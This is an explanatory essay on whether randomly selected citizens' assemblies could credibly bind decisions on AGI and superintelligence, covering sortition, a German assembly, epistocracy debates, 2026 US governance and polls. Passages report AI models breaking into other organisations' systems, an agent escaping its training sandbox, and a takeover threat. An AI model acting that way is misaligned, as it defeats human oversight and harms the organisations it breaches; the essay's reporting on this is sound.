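# Can a Citizens' Assembly Give Credible, Binding Guidance on AGI and Superintelligence?

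## What is a citizens' assembly, and what would one decide about AGI?

A citizens' assembly is a group of roughly 40 to 200 people, drawn by lot from the population, who study a public question, discuss it over several days or months and vote on recommendations. Choosing people for a public task by lottery instead of election is called sortition and dates back to ancient Athens. British Columbia held the first modern citizens' assembly in 2004, on electoral reform, and Ontario followed in 2006, according to Česnulaitytė in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar lottery-based forums have been held worldwide, but acknowledge that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

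Some political theorists and campaigners now want such assemblies to help decide whether, how fast, or on what terms companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the superintelligence that might follow it. Knowing what an assembly's members do helps in judging that idea.

### One assembly, from mandate to report

The German federal parliament, the Bundestag, ran a fairly ordinary assembly on food policy in 2023 and 2024. The assembly's final report, the Bundestag's *Bürgergutachten* (2024), describes each step.

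It began with a mandate. On 10 May 2023 the members of parliament voted to set up the assembly and fixed its questions: where the state should act on food and where it should keep out, what labels should tell shoppers, how to tax food, what to do about waste. Whoever writes the mandate has a good deal of power. Many members cared most about food education, but then learned that education belongs to Germany's sixteen states and that advice on it to the federal parliament would go nowhere. The theme did badly when they voted on topics, and several of them complained. (They later wrote a general recommendation on it anyway.)

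The lottery then ran in two steps. Organisers first drew just over eighty municipalities, picked 19,327 residents aged 16 or over at random from the local registers, and sent them letters of invitation. About one in nine, 2,220 people, said they were willing to take part. Of these volunteers, 71.5% had a university-level education, compared with about 26% in a representative sample of the country. To correct this imbalance, in the second step a computer program generated 1,000 possible assemblies of 160 people, each matching the population by age, sex, education, region and size of municipality, and the parliament's president, Bärbel Bas, publicly drew number 187. In that assembly, 33 of the 70 volunteers with the least schooling got seats, compared with 42 of the 1,588 with a university-level education.

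The organisers also balanced the group by diet, so it included 16 vegetarians and 4 vegans. An assembly on AGI would presumably need a similar balance, such as a quota for attitudes to AI, because people who answer a letter about AI may be more enthusiastic or more fearful about it than the general public.

An assembly can also become less representative after the draw, as members drop out. In Germany, 18 people left before the end, and illness and a rail strike kept more at home on the last weekend, so only 113 voted. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that young people, racial minorities and those with the least education dropped out at markedly higher rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Organisers often keep substitutes on standby for this reason.

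The German members met for three weekends in Berlin and six evenings online. They first named more than 70 topics, which a small editorial group reduced to seven fields. Each member then voted on the fields with three sticky dots, and labelling, animal welfare and affordability received the most votes. Experts with differing and sometimes opposed views briefed the members on each field. Eleven academics nominated by the parliamentary parties advised on the choice of experts and monitored the balance, and members could also suggest experts. Members of parliament answered questions about existing law. The assembly members also went on excursions, including one to a food bank, and did an exercise in which they had nine euros to buy dinner for a family of four.

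Members did most of their talking in groups of seven or eight, which the organisers reshuffled at random for most of the process. A neutral facilitator made sure everyone spoke, and fact-checkers were available to help with technical points. After each round, the groups shared their work with the whole assembly. This process reduced 69 proposals to nine bundles, from which the groups wrote twelve draft recommendations. The group working on a sugar tax split evenly and could not find a compromise, so it wrote one draft for the tax and one against. Neither is among the nine recommendations that the assembly ranked and sent to parliament.

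Before the vote, the academics commented on the drafts. They were asked to correct terms, point out who was legally responsible for what, and mention examples from abroad, without telling anyone how to vote. The groups took up many of the comments they received but dismissed some of the academics' comments. One can read those dismissals as healthy independence or as what critics fear from an assembly on a more dangerous subject.

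A recommendation passed if more than half of those entitled to vote said yes. Free school and nursery lunches for all children ranked first, with 87.6% in favour. Members rated each successful recommendation for importance from one to six, added minority positions to the report, and handed it to the Bundestag on 20 February 2024. "In the end, MPs decide," Bas had said at the time of the draw, as *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) reports. Two years after the handover, the government and parliament had implemented none of the recommendations, according to *'I googled it first'* (2026), an interview with two former members.

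### How an assembly differs from a poll, a referendum and a jury

An opinion poll records what people think when asked, usually with no preparation. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls can give only broad indications of how the public sees different proposals for regulating AI. A referendum gives every voter a say, and its result often binds the government, but voters don't have to hear any evidence first. An assembly includes fewer people than a referendum but gives them more time and information. A referendum can also follow an assembly. After an Irish assembly of 2016–2018 recommended changing the constitution's article on abortion, the government put the change to a referendum.

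Several other methods share the lottery and the briefings, and political scientists call them all mini-publics. A citizens' jury is a smaller, shorter version of an assembly. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, traces it to Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center in the United States in 1971, and the Deliberative Poll to the political scientist James Fishkin in 1988. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced reading, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again, usually comparing them with a control group. The result is the change in their answers, so participants don't have to draft or agree on anything. Consensus conferences are smaller still, and organisers have used them especially for new technologies.

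The averages that Česnulaitytė gives for these methods show how different they are in practice:

| Method | People | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | Joint recommendations |
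| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1.6 | One session | Survey answers before and after |

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes the method, notes that organisers in different countries call much the same thing an assembly, a jury, a panel or a council. The OECD researchers classified five self-described assemblies as juries because of their design, which left six assemblies against 115 juries and panels. Much of what is known about how lay people cope in "assemblies" therefore comes from people who met for four days or fewer, and it may not fully apply to a body that meets for most of a year. The German food assembly falls somewhere between these two kinds of body, with many members but few meeting days.

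### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Here, AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Both definitions are imprecise. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to at least match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, which researchers can test with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities, and argues that it is hard to tell how close anyone is to AGI without an agreed way to measure general intelligence.

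Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing how many things a system can do from how well it does them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees these as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. Because they were general, Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. Others in the field think it has not arrived. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn.

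OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that it was. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on another called AutomationBench. Within days, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, long one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer can check and to verify it. Neither Brockman nor Huang said what definition of AGI he was using, and the AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test exists.

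An assembly's recommendation that began "once AGI exists, companies must..." would settle very little, since people would keep arguing about whether the condition had been met. The members, or whoever writes their mandate, would have to name particular abilities or harms instead.

### Four questions an assembly might face

**Should anyone build superintelligence at all?** Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow even the pursuit of AGI, and argue that the public may lose the chance to shape that pursuit if it does not do so now. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence as an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. But a prohibition might postpone or forfeit the faster science, higher productivity and help with unsolved problems that people hope superintelligence would bring.

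**What risk is acceptable?** An assembly could set a risk limit, the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. For instance, it might prohibit anyone from training a model unless the chance of its causing mass deaths is below some figure. Companies now largely choose such thresholds themselves. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that outside evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals by judging it against its own thresholds.

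**How fast should development go?** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for easing the pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among chief executives will not stop the race, because each company and each government fears that the others will keep going. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share the stag but grabs a hare if they stop trusting the others. They propose verification plus a global citizens' assembly to serve as a witness that all sides find credible.

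**Who should control AGI, and who should benefit from it?** Private companies, a national government or an international body could control it. The gains could go to shareholders, or reach everyone through taxes, public ownership or cheap access. People who agree entirely about the risks could still disagree about both questions.

These are not all the same kind of task. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay by someone sympathetic to the method, argues that "AI governance" lumps together several functions, and that the right role for an assembly depends partly on separating them.

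### The objection

Critics have a serious reply to all this. The members of the German assembly had eaten, shopped and packed school lunches all their lives. None of the people on an AGI assembly would have met a superintelligence, and neither would any of the experts briefing them. Those experts disagree about the basics, so members could not simply go along with a consensus. And a mistake might be impossible to undo, and would fall on billions of people who had no part in the vote. Put as an argument, the objection runs:

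1. Decisions about whether, how fast and on what terms to build AGI turn on technical facts, such as what the systems can do and whether safeguards will hold.
2. Lay people cannot assess those facts, even after briefings.
3. Binding power over a decision should go only to people who can assess the facts on which it turns.
4. Therefore a citizens' assembly may at most advise on AGI.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. A critic of this kind accepts the German arrangement, in which citizens recommend and others decide. The critic objects only to binding guidance, meaning a conclusion that some authority or company must follow, or may set aside only through a demanding procedure set in advance.

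The first premise depends on how much of each decision is technical. A risk limit, for example, seems to combine an estimate of how likely a disaster is with a judgment about how much danger is worth accepting, and only the estimate clearly requires an engineer. The second premise is about what people can do, so evidence can count for or against it: how much lay participants learn, whether they can tell which of two disagreeing experts to trust, whether a second assembly would reach the same verdict, and how earlier assemblies have handled technical subjects, including AI. The third is a moral claim about who may rule whom, which test scores can't settle. It needs an argument for why ordinary people should have authority over AGI when others know more.

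Answering the objection would not give an assembly any power. A law, contract or political promise would have to make its conclusions binding to some degree. The conclusions would also have to arrive in time and apply to the countries and companies building the systems.

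## Why give ordinary people authority over AGI instead of experts?

The critic's moral premise, that binding power should go only to people who can assess the facts, is at least as old as Plato. Book VI of the *Republic* compares a democracy to a ship. The owner, who represents the people, is big and strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors, who represent politicians, fight over the helm and flatter the owner to get it, though none of them has studied navigation and they deny that anyone can teach it. They dismiss the one true navigator, who studies the seasons, winds and stars, as a useless stargazer.

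Plato's ship analogy is more persuasive about how to steer than about where to go. The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port but has no special standing to choose which port. Plato would have disagreed, because he thought properly trained rulers could know what is good as well as how to achieve it, but few people today would say this of AI engineers.

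### Brennan's right to competent decisions

The American philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known modern defender of something like Plato's view. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues for trying epistocracy, rule by those who know most or a system that gives them more political power than others. He starts from a criminal trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence and convict on a whim, or because they believe a bizarre conspiracy theory. The defendant has a serious complaint, even if the court chose the jurors fairly and they happened to reach the right verdict.

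Brennan draws a "competence principle" from cases like this. It holds that taking people's lives, liberty or property, or seriously damaging their prospects, is presumptively unjust when the deciding body is incompetent, or when it decides incompetently or in bad faith. He thinks elections routinely violate this principle. Voters impose their choice on everyone, yet decades of surveys show that many of them know very little about politics. They also have little reason to learn more, since a single vote almost never changes a result. He discusses several remedies, such as an exam for voters, extra votes for the better informed, or a veto for a council of people who have passed a test.

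The principle applies especially to AGI, because a bad jury can ruin one defendant's life, while a bad decision about superintelligence could kill everyone. But it applies to whoever decides, including a company's board or a president's advisers. It also applies to each decision separately, since a brilliant engineer may be competent to judge whether a safeguard works but not how a country should share the wealth that AGI creates.

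One of the arrangements Brennan considers looks much like a citizens' assembly. In an "enfranchisement lottery", an idea he takes from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, nobody has the vote by default. Shortly before an election, a lottery picks some thousands of citizens, who earn the vote by taking part in exercises meant to make them competent, such as deliberating with one another. Brennan doubts that real deliberation does people much good, but evidence about what assembly members learn could confirm or remove that doubt. He does not object in principle to a body of briefed lay people holding power, provided they are competent by the end.

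### Estlund's reply: "what makes you boss?"

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", accepts more of Plato's argument than most democrats do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he agrees that some political decisions are better than others, regardless of how people vote, and that some people are better at identifying them. But he denies that their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a nutritionist who knows what her neighbour ought to eat still has no right to order him to eat it.

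Estlund argues that authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. This doesn't require everyone's actual consent, which no government has ever had. Qualified views include the wide range that reasonable people hold, but not crazy or vicious ones. He thinks rule by experts doesn't meet this standard, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They could object even to a plain criterion like education, because educated people may share biases tied to their class or race, including some that nobody has identified yet, and these could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

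It is hard to decide who counts as an expert on AI. People with long careers in the field disagree even about whether AGI has arrived, and the experts could be the people who build the models, those who study how they fail, or economists and security analysts. Whoever chooses the experts also partly decides the policy.

However, Estlund argues that a procedure has authority partly because it tends to reach good decisions. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but hardly anyone thinks a government should choose its policies that way. In his view, a procedure must do better than chance and at least as well as any other procedure that passes the acceptability test.

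Brennan answers the boss question by saying he never claimed that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. He can also apply Estlund's test to majority rule and ask why a reasonable person must accept the rule of an ignorant majority. This seems right as far as it goes. Estlund has shown that the leading AI companies can't claim authority over AGI just because they understand it best, but he hasn't shown that an uninformed body may hold that authority.

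An assembly does fairly well on Estlund's test, because a lottery doesn't rank anyone's judgment above anyone else's. It isn't a perfect fit. In the German food assembly only about one in nine of those invited were willing to serve, so the lottery really chose among volunteers, and the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a binding assembly would ask all other citizens to defer blindly to it. How well an assembly does on Brennan's test depends on what its members can learn and how they reason together. (Landemore, for one, argues that a group's diversity can make it wiser than its cleverest members.)

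### Does being at risk give people a say?

A more direct argument for including the public is that AI would change their lives. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus both urged the US Congress to create an agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out that neither man had mentioned the billions of people whose lives AI would change. They proposed a global assembly, preferably commissioned by the United Nations, to set the boundaries of AI, and local assemblies to work out policies within them. Lazar and Pascal likewise write of "the affected public".

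The underlying idea is that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. Stated this broadly, the principle is false, as Robert Nozick's standard counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) shows. If four men want to marry the same woman, her choice will affect all of them deeply, but they don't get a vote because the decision is hers.

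A narrower version of the principle avoids this counterexample by giving people a say when a decision threatens something they have a right to. The rejected suitors had no right to what they lost, but people exposed to a serious chance of being killed do have a right to their lives. A company that wants to expose people to that chance owes them a justification and should normally ask them first. With AGI, it can't ask each person individually, because a single refusal would stop everything, and nobody can opt out by declining to use the product. Some collective procedure therefore has to stand in for individual consent. On this view, people's claim to a say gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse.

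One objection is that being in danger doesn't make anyone competent. Everybody on an aeroplane has a vital interest in the landing, but it would be mad to let the passengers vote on how to land. Defenders of public involvement tend to prefer the example of surgery. A patient can't perform a heart operation, or even follow most of what happens in one, but the surgeon must still explain the risks and let the patient decide whether to accept them. If the patient agrees, the surgeon decides how to operate.

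The surgical example is better than the aeroplane for a question like "how much risk is acceptable?", but Brennan would point out a weakness in it. A patient who chooses foolishly mostly harms himself, while an assembly member who does so helps to impose the result on millions of other people. Because those people are also at risk, they have a claim to be heard and, by the competence principle, a claim that whoever decides should know what they are doing. Both claims rest on the same danger, so it would be odd to honour one by ignoring the other.

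An assembly gives most people only a limited, indirect say. In a country with 200 million adults, an assembly of 160 gives each adult a one in 1.25 million chance of taking part. Those who aren't chosen have to rely on the members resembling them and hearing the arguments they themselves would have wanted to raise. A national assembly doesn't give even this indirect say to people in other countries, who might face the same danger.

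### Who decides in 2026?

The comparison so far has been between lay people and a body of knowledgeable, impartial experts, but no such body is in charge of AGI. In the United States, the real alternatives to an assembly are legislators, companies and executive officials, and each has a different problem.

Most legislators are lay people too. Members of Congress come mainly from politics, business and law, and in 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed specialists to advise it. Congress still legislates on nuclear power and medicines, relying on hearings, staff and the members who know the subject. If briefed lay people could never be competent to make binding decisions about technology, most of those laws would be illegitimate. Legislators do have a real advantage over assembly members, because they serve for years, have permanent staff and can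 lose their seats, while assembly members go home after a few months and answer to nobody. That advantage helps less when legislators don't act, and *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the companies as filling a vacuum that Congress has left.

The companies know the most about their own systems, but they also stand to gain the most from building them. Their knowledge is of little use if their leaders have reasons to ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Money doesn't explain everything these companies do. Altman said OpenAI would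 put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day he spoke, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems.

In an interview that Austin quotes, Altman also argued for putting up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. He may be right, and people make similar trades with cars and medicines. But someone can know how to train a model without knowing how many bad things are worth accepting, or who should suffer them.

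On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page accord, they promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). According to Basu, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

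Before the signing, Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. The morning after it, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had been in the room, revealed that his agency was already investigating several of the signatories. Austin suspects that the administration can now approve the cooperation it likes and use antitrust law against any that would slow development. Austin is arguing a case and inferring the administration's motives, but if this is even partly right, a company that wanted to be more careful could have trouble agreeing with its rivals to do so.

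Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. (Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time.) OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) lists its planned tasks as supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting accidents, working out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The scientific advisers under discussion are well qualified and include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's AI testing centre.

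The body's weakness is that no government agency would oversee it. Its model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Austin points out that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody has yet specified the new body's enforcement powers. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight, but according to 李, that plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so it has a large stake in the pace of AI development.

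Officials don't have the same financial stake in the outcome, or at least they shouldn't, but the problem with them in 2026 has been secrecy. In June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The final version gave the government 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The scheme is voluntary, and the legal site Just Security argues that a compulsory one would have needed authority from Congress.

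Companies' cooperation looked less voluntary after the White House used export controls to block the release of two Anthropic models, and then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved. The news site PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. The administration completed its written framework around the start of August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't tell, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

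Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. It objected that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. One is the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The government withheld the framework under freedom-of-information exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal discussions.

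Some of this secrecy may be justified, since details of how officials test a model for hacking skills could help hackers. It's harder to see why outsiders can't know which models the rules cover. Secrecy would also be a problem for an assembly, because its members would presumably lack security clearance. They might have to decide without information about a model that officials have, or trust someone's summary of it.

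### What the polls show

If companies and officials are deciding without the public, one option is to ask the public what it wants, as pollsters have been doing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, the research centre AP-NORC, and *The Economist* with YouGov.

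| Pollster and dates | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
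| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", "not developing fast enough" or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
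| *The Economist*/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

In every poll, a majority favored caution. Four of the polls published results by party, and in three of those a majority of Republicans favored caution too. The exception was the CBS poll, in which 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. It is hard to argue from these figures that the public wants AI to go faster.

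The polls don't show much more than that. CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and the share wanting companies to stop or slow down was 55% in one and 77% in the other. Events in between may have changed some people's minds, but the questions also differed. Quinnipiac mentioned "powerful" systems and tied the delay to checking their safety, which makes it sound temporary and sensible. None of the five questions mentioned what downsides slowing down might have or what China would do meanwhile, and China is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

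The choices a poll offers affect its results as much as the wording does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people sign up for. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could truthfully report either that most voters prefer a ban or that most reject one. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, though these included worker retraining, which probably made them more attractive.

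These voters may have held a coherent view, ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, but a headline about any one of the questions would hide that ranking. People also answer questions they have never thought about. In an experiment in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

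A considered judgment requires time, evidence, the best case for the other side, and a chance to change one's mind after hearing it. A telephone or web survey doesn't provide these. The judgment also has to be specific enough to act on. "Slow down" leaves open which companies should slow down, by how much, who would check, and what would justify speeding up again. The polls don't answer those questions, but they are a good reason to ask the public properly.

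### How good does an assembly have to be?

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, which condemns an existing institution for falling short of an ideal one. Critics of assemblies make this mistake when they reject them because their members would understand AI less well than an ideal panel of experts. Enthusiasts also make it when they compare a hypothetical, well-run assembly with the actual White House accord. A fair comparison is between a realistic assembly, with dropouts and flawed briefings, and the companies and officials who would otherwise decide.

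The comparison should also include an independent AI agency with legal powers, expert staff and public hearings, which the United States doesn't yet have. Such an agency could well be better than an assembly at inspecting models. But someone would still have to decide how much risk the agency should allow, and an assembly might be a candidate for that job even if it would be very bad at inspecting models.

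An assembly that only advises need only be worth the money and add something that legislators, companies and officials don't already have, such as the informed views of people with no financial stake in the result. Its mistakes can do limited damage because someone else can reject them. If it makes ten recommendations, two of them harmful, and the government spots one of the two, only one harmful decision gets through, whereas both would if the recommendations were binding. But the government can also reject the eight good ones, as the fate of the German food assembly's proposals suggests.

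If an assembly's conclusions are binding, it isn't enough for the assembly to do better than the present arrangements. The companies and officials of 2026 set a poor standard, and an assembly could improve on them and still be too unreliable to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence. Under Brennan's principle, there would have to be good evidence beforehand that such a body decides this kind of question competently. Under Estlund's test, the people it binds must also have reason to accept its authority, including those who lose the vote and those who never had a chance of selection. The evidence should be strongest where a mistake would be permanent, as it would be if the assembly permitted development that ended in catastrophe. A later assembly could lift a needless pause, though by then people might have died whom better medicine would have saved, or a less careful rival might have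 got ahead.

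## Which decisions about AGI need technical knowledge?

The critic's first premise is that decisions about AGI depend on technical facts. Many supporters of assemblies reply that citizens should set the values and experts should supply the facts. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a version of this division for democracy in general in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose society's aims while legislators, officials and specialists work out the means. Bambrough made a similar point in his reply to Plato, arguing that a navigator has no special standing to choose the port.

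If the division always worked, lay people could have binding power over AGI without knowing how a model works, because they would never have to decide anything technical. It works well for some decisions and badly for others.

### Four kinds of task

Xiyue's August 2026 forum essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* divides AI governance into four tasks.

One task is to state society's values, including how much risk it will bear to get what it wants. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this. The task isn't urgent, so the assemblies' slowness does no harm and may even help.

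Assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, because investigators have to work fast and need specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which the company was training it. Finding the cause of such an incident can take a lot of work. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments in which its models learn by trial and reward, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

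Choosing an emergency response falls in between. Xiyue would have an assembly set limits on emergency action beforehand and let officials act quickly within them. The fourth task, reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, also suits an assembly, because members can compare what officials did with the norms citizens set.

Xiyue's verdicts seem sensible, but the reviewing task needs more technical knowledge than the essay allows. Suppose a company's staff warned that a model might break out, its managers ignored them, and the model did break out. Whether the managers behaved badly depends partly on how credible the warning was at the time, and members would need engineers to tell them. (American juries in medical negligence trials are in a similar position, and hear doctors testify about what a competent doctor would have done.)

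Xiyue's example of an assembly stating values, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, is also an odd fit. The government gave that assembly its target for cutting emissions, and the members proposed policies for reaching it. This is nearly the reverse of the usual proposal, in which citizens choose the aims and leave the means to others. The members had to judge which burdens were fair, but they did so while choosing between actual policies.

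Values usually come up in politics this way. The decision whether to delay AGI, for instance, doesn't fall wholly under any one of the four tasks.

### Is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose an assembly must decide whether companies should wait a year before training a much more powerful model. Let B be the harm from waiting, which includes delayed medicines and lost income. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability of a catastrophe without the delay. The delay lowers that probability by d.

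Without the delay, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is (p − d) × L, plus the cost B. The delay is worthwhile when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

d × L > B

Now suppose the members judge the catastrophe to be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, so that L = 1,000 × B. The delay is then worthwhile if d is more than 1/1,000, or 0.1%. They ask the experts for d, and the estimates range from 0.01% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but surveys of AI researchers also find very wide disagreement about the risk of catastrophe.

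| Estimate of d | Expected loss avoided | Is a delay costing B worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 × B | No |
| 0.1% | B | Breaks even |
| 1% | 10 × B | Yes |
| 10% | 100 × B | Yes |

The members have settled their values, even putting a number on them, and they still don't know what to do. Their values alone would decide whether to wait only if they were fairly extreme. Waiting would be the better choice even on the lowest estimate of the risk if the members thought the catastrophe more than 10,000 times as bad as the delay, and the worse choice even on the highest estimate if they thought it less than ten times as bad.

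They could average the estimates, weighted by how far they trust each one, but the average depends heavily on the highest figure. Suppose the members are 99% sure that the true value is 0.01% and give a 1% chance to its being 10%. The average is about 0.11%, just above the threshold, so by this method they should delay, even though they are almost certain that the delay isn't worth it. Some people would call that prudent, while others would say it gives the decision to whichever expert gives the highest estimate. Either way, the result depends on how much the members trust particular experts, which they can't work out by deciding what they value.

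The quantity d is the amount by which a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe, not the risk itself. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely, but that a year's delay would make no difference, should put d at zero and oppose the delay. If they instead put the risk at 1% and expected a year of safety work to halve it, d would be 0.5 percentage points and they should support the delay. An assembly therefore needs to ask experts how much a delay would reduce the risk, not only how large the risk is.

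Estimating d takes more than knowledge of AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from research that makes models more capable to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that doing this from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to put a more durable arrangement in place. The value of the delay therefore depends on what governments do with it, which machine-learning engineers have no special ability to predict.

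A badly designed delay might make d negative. During a limit on training, researchers can keep discovering better methods without using them, and spies could steal those methods. If the limit ends, or one company breaks it, progress could catch up very quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stock of unused progress an overhang. They note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one, but they don't think this makes slowing down a mistake, because the extra time may be worth more than what the later acceleration takes away.

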